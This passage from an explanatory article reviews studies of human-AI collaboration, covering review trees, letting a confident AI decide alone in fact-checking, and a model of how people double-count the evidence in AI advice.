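The tree helps weak performers most, but only if a better performer breaks the tie. In a dataset of hotel reviews, people working alone were barely better than chance at spotting fakes, and the tree did worse than some forms of AI advice with explanations. The AI was right on 87% of those reviews, so people who knew almost nothing would have done better to follow it.

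Much of the tree's advantage comes from the fact that people who receive advice often stick with their own answers. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched only 34% of the time, whereas the second person in the tree independently agreed with the AI 71% of the time. But when the AI was wrong, advised people kept their right answer 80% of the time, while the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. The tree therefore accepts more of the AI's right answers but also more of its errors, which was worthwhile because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

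The tree works as a majority vote of three, since whichever answer gets two votes wins. If all three make independent errors, who goes first affects the amount of work but not the accuracy. Suppose the invented novice (60% right) and expert (85%) use the tree with an AI that is right 80% of the time. They get 85.4% right in either order, but if the novice goes first, the expert has to look at only 44% of the cases.

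The expert could reach higher accuracy (87.6%) by reading every case with the AI's advice. A clinic with plenty of specialists might prefer that, while one with few might accept slightly lower accuracy to save more than half of its specialists' time. The tree would probably do less well with real people than this calculation suggests, because cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too, and the second person's 47% shows how much that matters.

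### Letting the AI decide when it is confident

Another way to stop people from overruling correct advice is to leave them out of the decision. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested this in their fact-checking experiment, in which ordinary Americans judged whether statements were true. The AI, GPT-4o, estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers adjusted these estimates to match how often such statements were true.

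People did worse than the AI when it was confident, because they gave too much weight to their own opinion. But when the AI put the chance at 50%, they were right 62% of the time. The researchers first determined the cutoff, then compared five arrangements. The table also includes the AI working alone. The times are averages over all statements, including those that no person looked at.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
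|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People with the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People with only a low, middling or high probability | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI alone | 73.3% | None |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without help | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest with its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

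In the most accurate arrangement, the AI decided whenever its probability was below 33% or above 69%, and people decided the rest. This gave better results than showing people the AI's opinion on every statement, and took less than half the time. Showing people the AI's opinion on the statements left to them added little.

These cut-offs suit lay people. An AI should take over when it is more likely to be right than the person it would replace, so a professional fact-checker who got 85% of the doubtful statements right should presumably decide many more of them. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimated that adjusting the arrangement to each person's early accuracy, effort or understanding of the task would bring little benefit. One reason is that small changes to a cut-off near its best value make little difference. The participants were also all lay people, and professionals could differ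 from them enough for an adjustment to matter.

Human involvement in this task also helps less as AI improves. The researchers estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model from mid-2026, the best arrangement would still send some statements to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

### How much the AI adds to what a person knows

A more accurate AI is not always a more useful adviser, because it may mostly repeat what the user already knows. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, 2026) built a mathematical model to work out when to withhold an AI's advice, show it, or let the AI decide alone. They treat the evidence on a yes-or-no question as a set of cues, such as features of an X-ray. The person and the AI each see some of the cues, and λ is the share of the AI's cues that the person also sees.

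Write τ_H for the strength of the person's evidence and τ_A for the strength of the AI's. Each is proportional to the number of cues. Suppose the person forgets about the overlap and gives the AI's evidence a weight of β, where 1 means taking it at face value. Then

**chance of being right = Φ[(τ_H + βτ_A) / √(2(τ_H + β²τ_A + 2βλτ_A))]**

where Φ turns the strength of the combined evidence into a probability, using the normal distribution. The term with λ is the penalty for counting shared cues twice.

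If the AI picks up cues at random, λ on average equals the share of all cues that the person knows. An expert who knows 80% of the cues relevant to a question therefore already knows about 80% of the AI's cues, however capable the AI is. A novice shares fewer cues with the AI, so counting the shared cues twice does less harm.

In an invented example with 100 equally useful cues, a novice detects 20, an expert detects 80 and the AI detects 40. On its own, the AI is right 76.8% of the time.

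| | Alone | Takes the AI at face value | Gives the AI a quarter of that weight | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice (λ = 0.2) | 69.8% | 78.7% | 75.0% | 78.9% |
| Expert (λ = 0.8) | 85.0% | 84.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |

The novice does almost as well as possible by taking the AI at face value, and loses nearly 4 points by distrusting it. The expert does slightly worse by taking it at face value than by ignoring it, and does best by giving it much less weight. Kong and colleagues conclude that some distrust can protect people who count evidence twice, so persuading users to trust an accurate AI fully could harm the more knowledgeable ones. In this example, though, full trust harms the expert far less than distrust harms the novice.

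Reducing the double-counting itself would be better. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), which also models the problem, suggests training or better interfaces. But a reminder wasn't enough for the Danish physicians. Life Science Network's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (2026) suggests an interface that shows radiologists how unsure the AI is and prompts them to look for other evidence.

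Kong and colleagues applied their model to data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-4o or a weaker AI, Llama-3.1-8b. AI help raised accuracy by 21 points, although people gave it only about 28% of the weight they should have. GPT-4o alone would still have done better than people using its help. Trusting GPT-4o the right amount would have added about 2.6 points, compared with almost nothing for Llama. The data contained too little overlap to measure well how much people neglected it, so the model's prediction about experts still needs a direct test.

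The model also suggests changing the AI instead of the user. Training the AI to provide cues that people lack could improve the joint accuracy of person and AI, even if the AI became no more accurate by itself. Almost any accurate AI already provides such cues to novices, but an AI for experts would need to concentrate on what experts miss.
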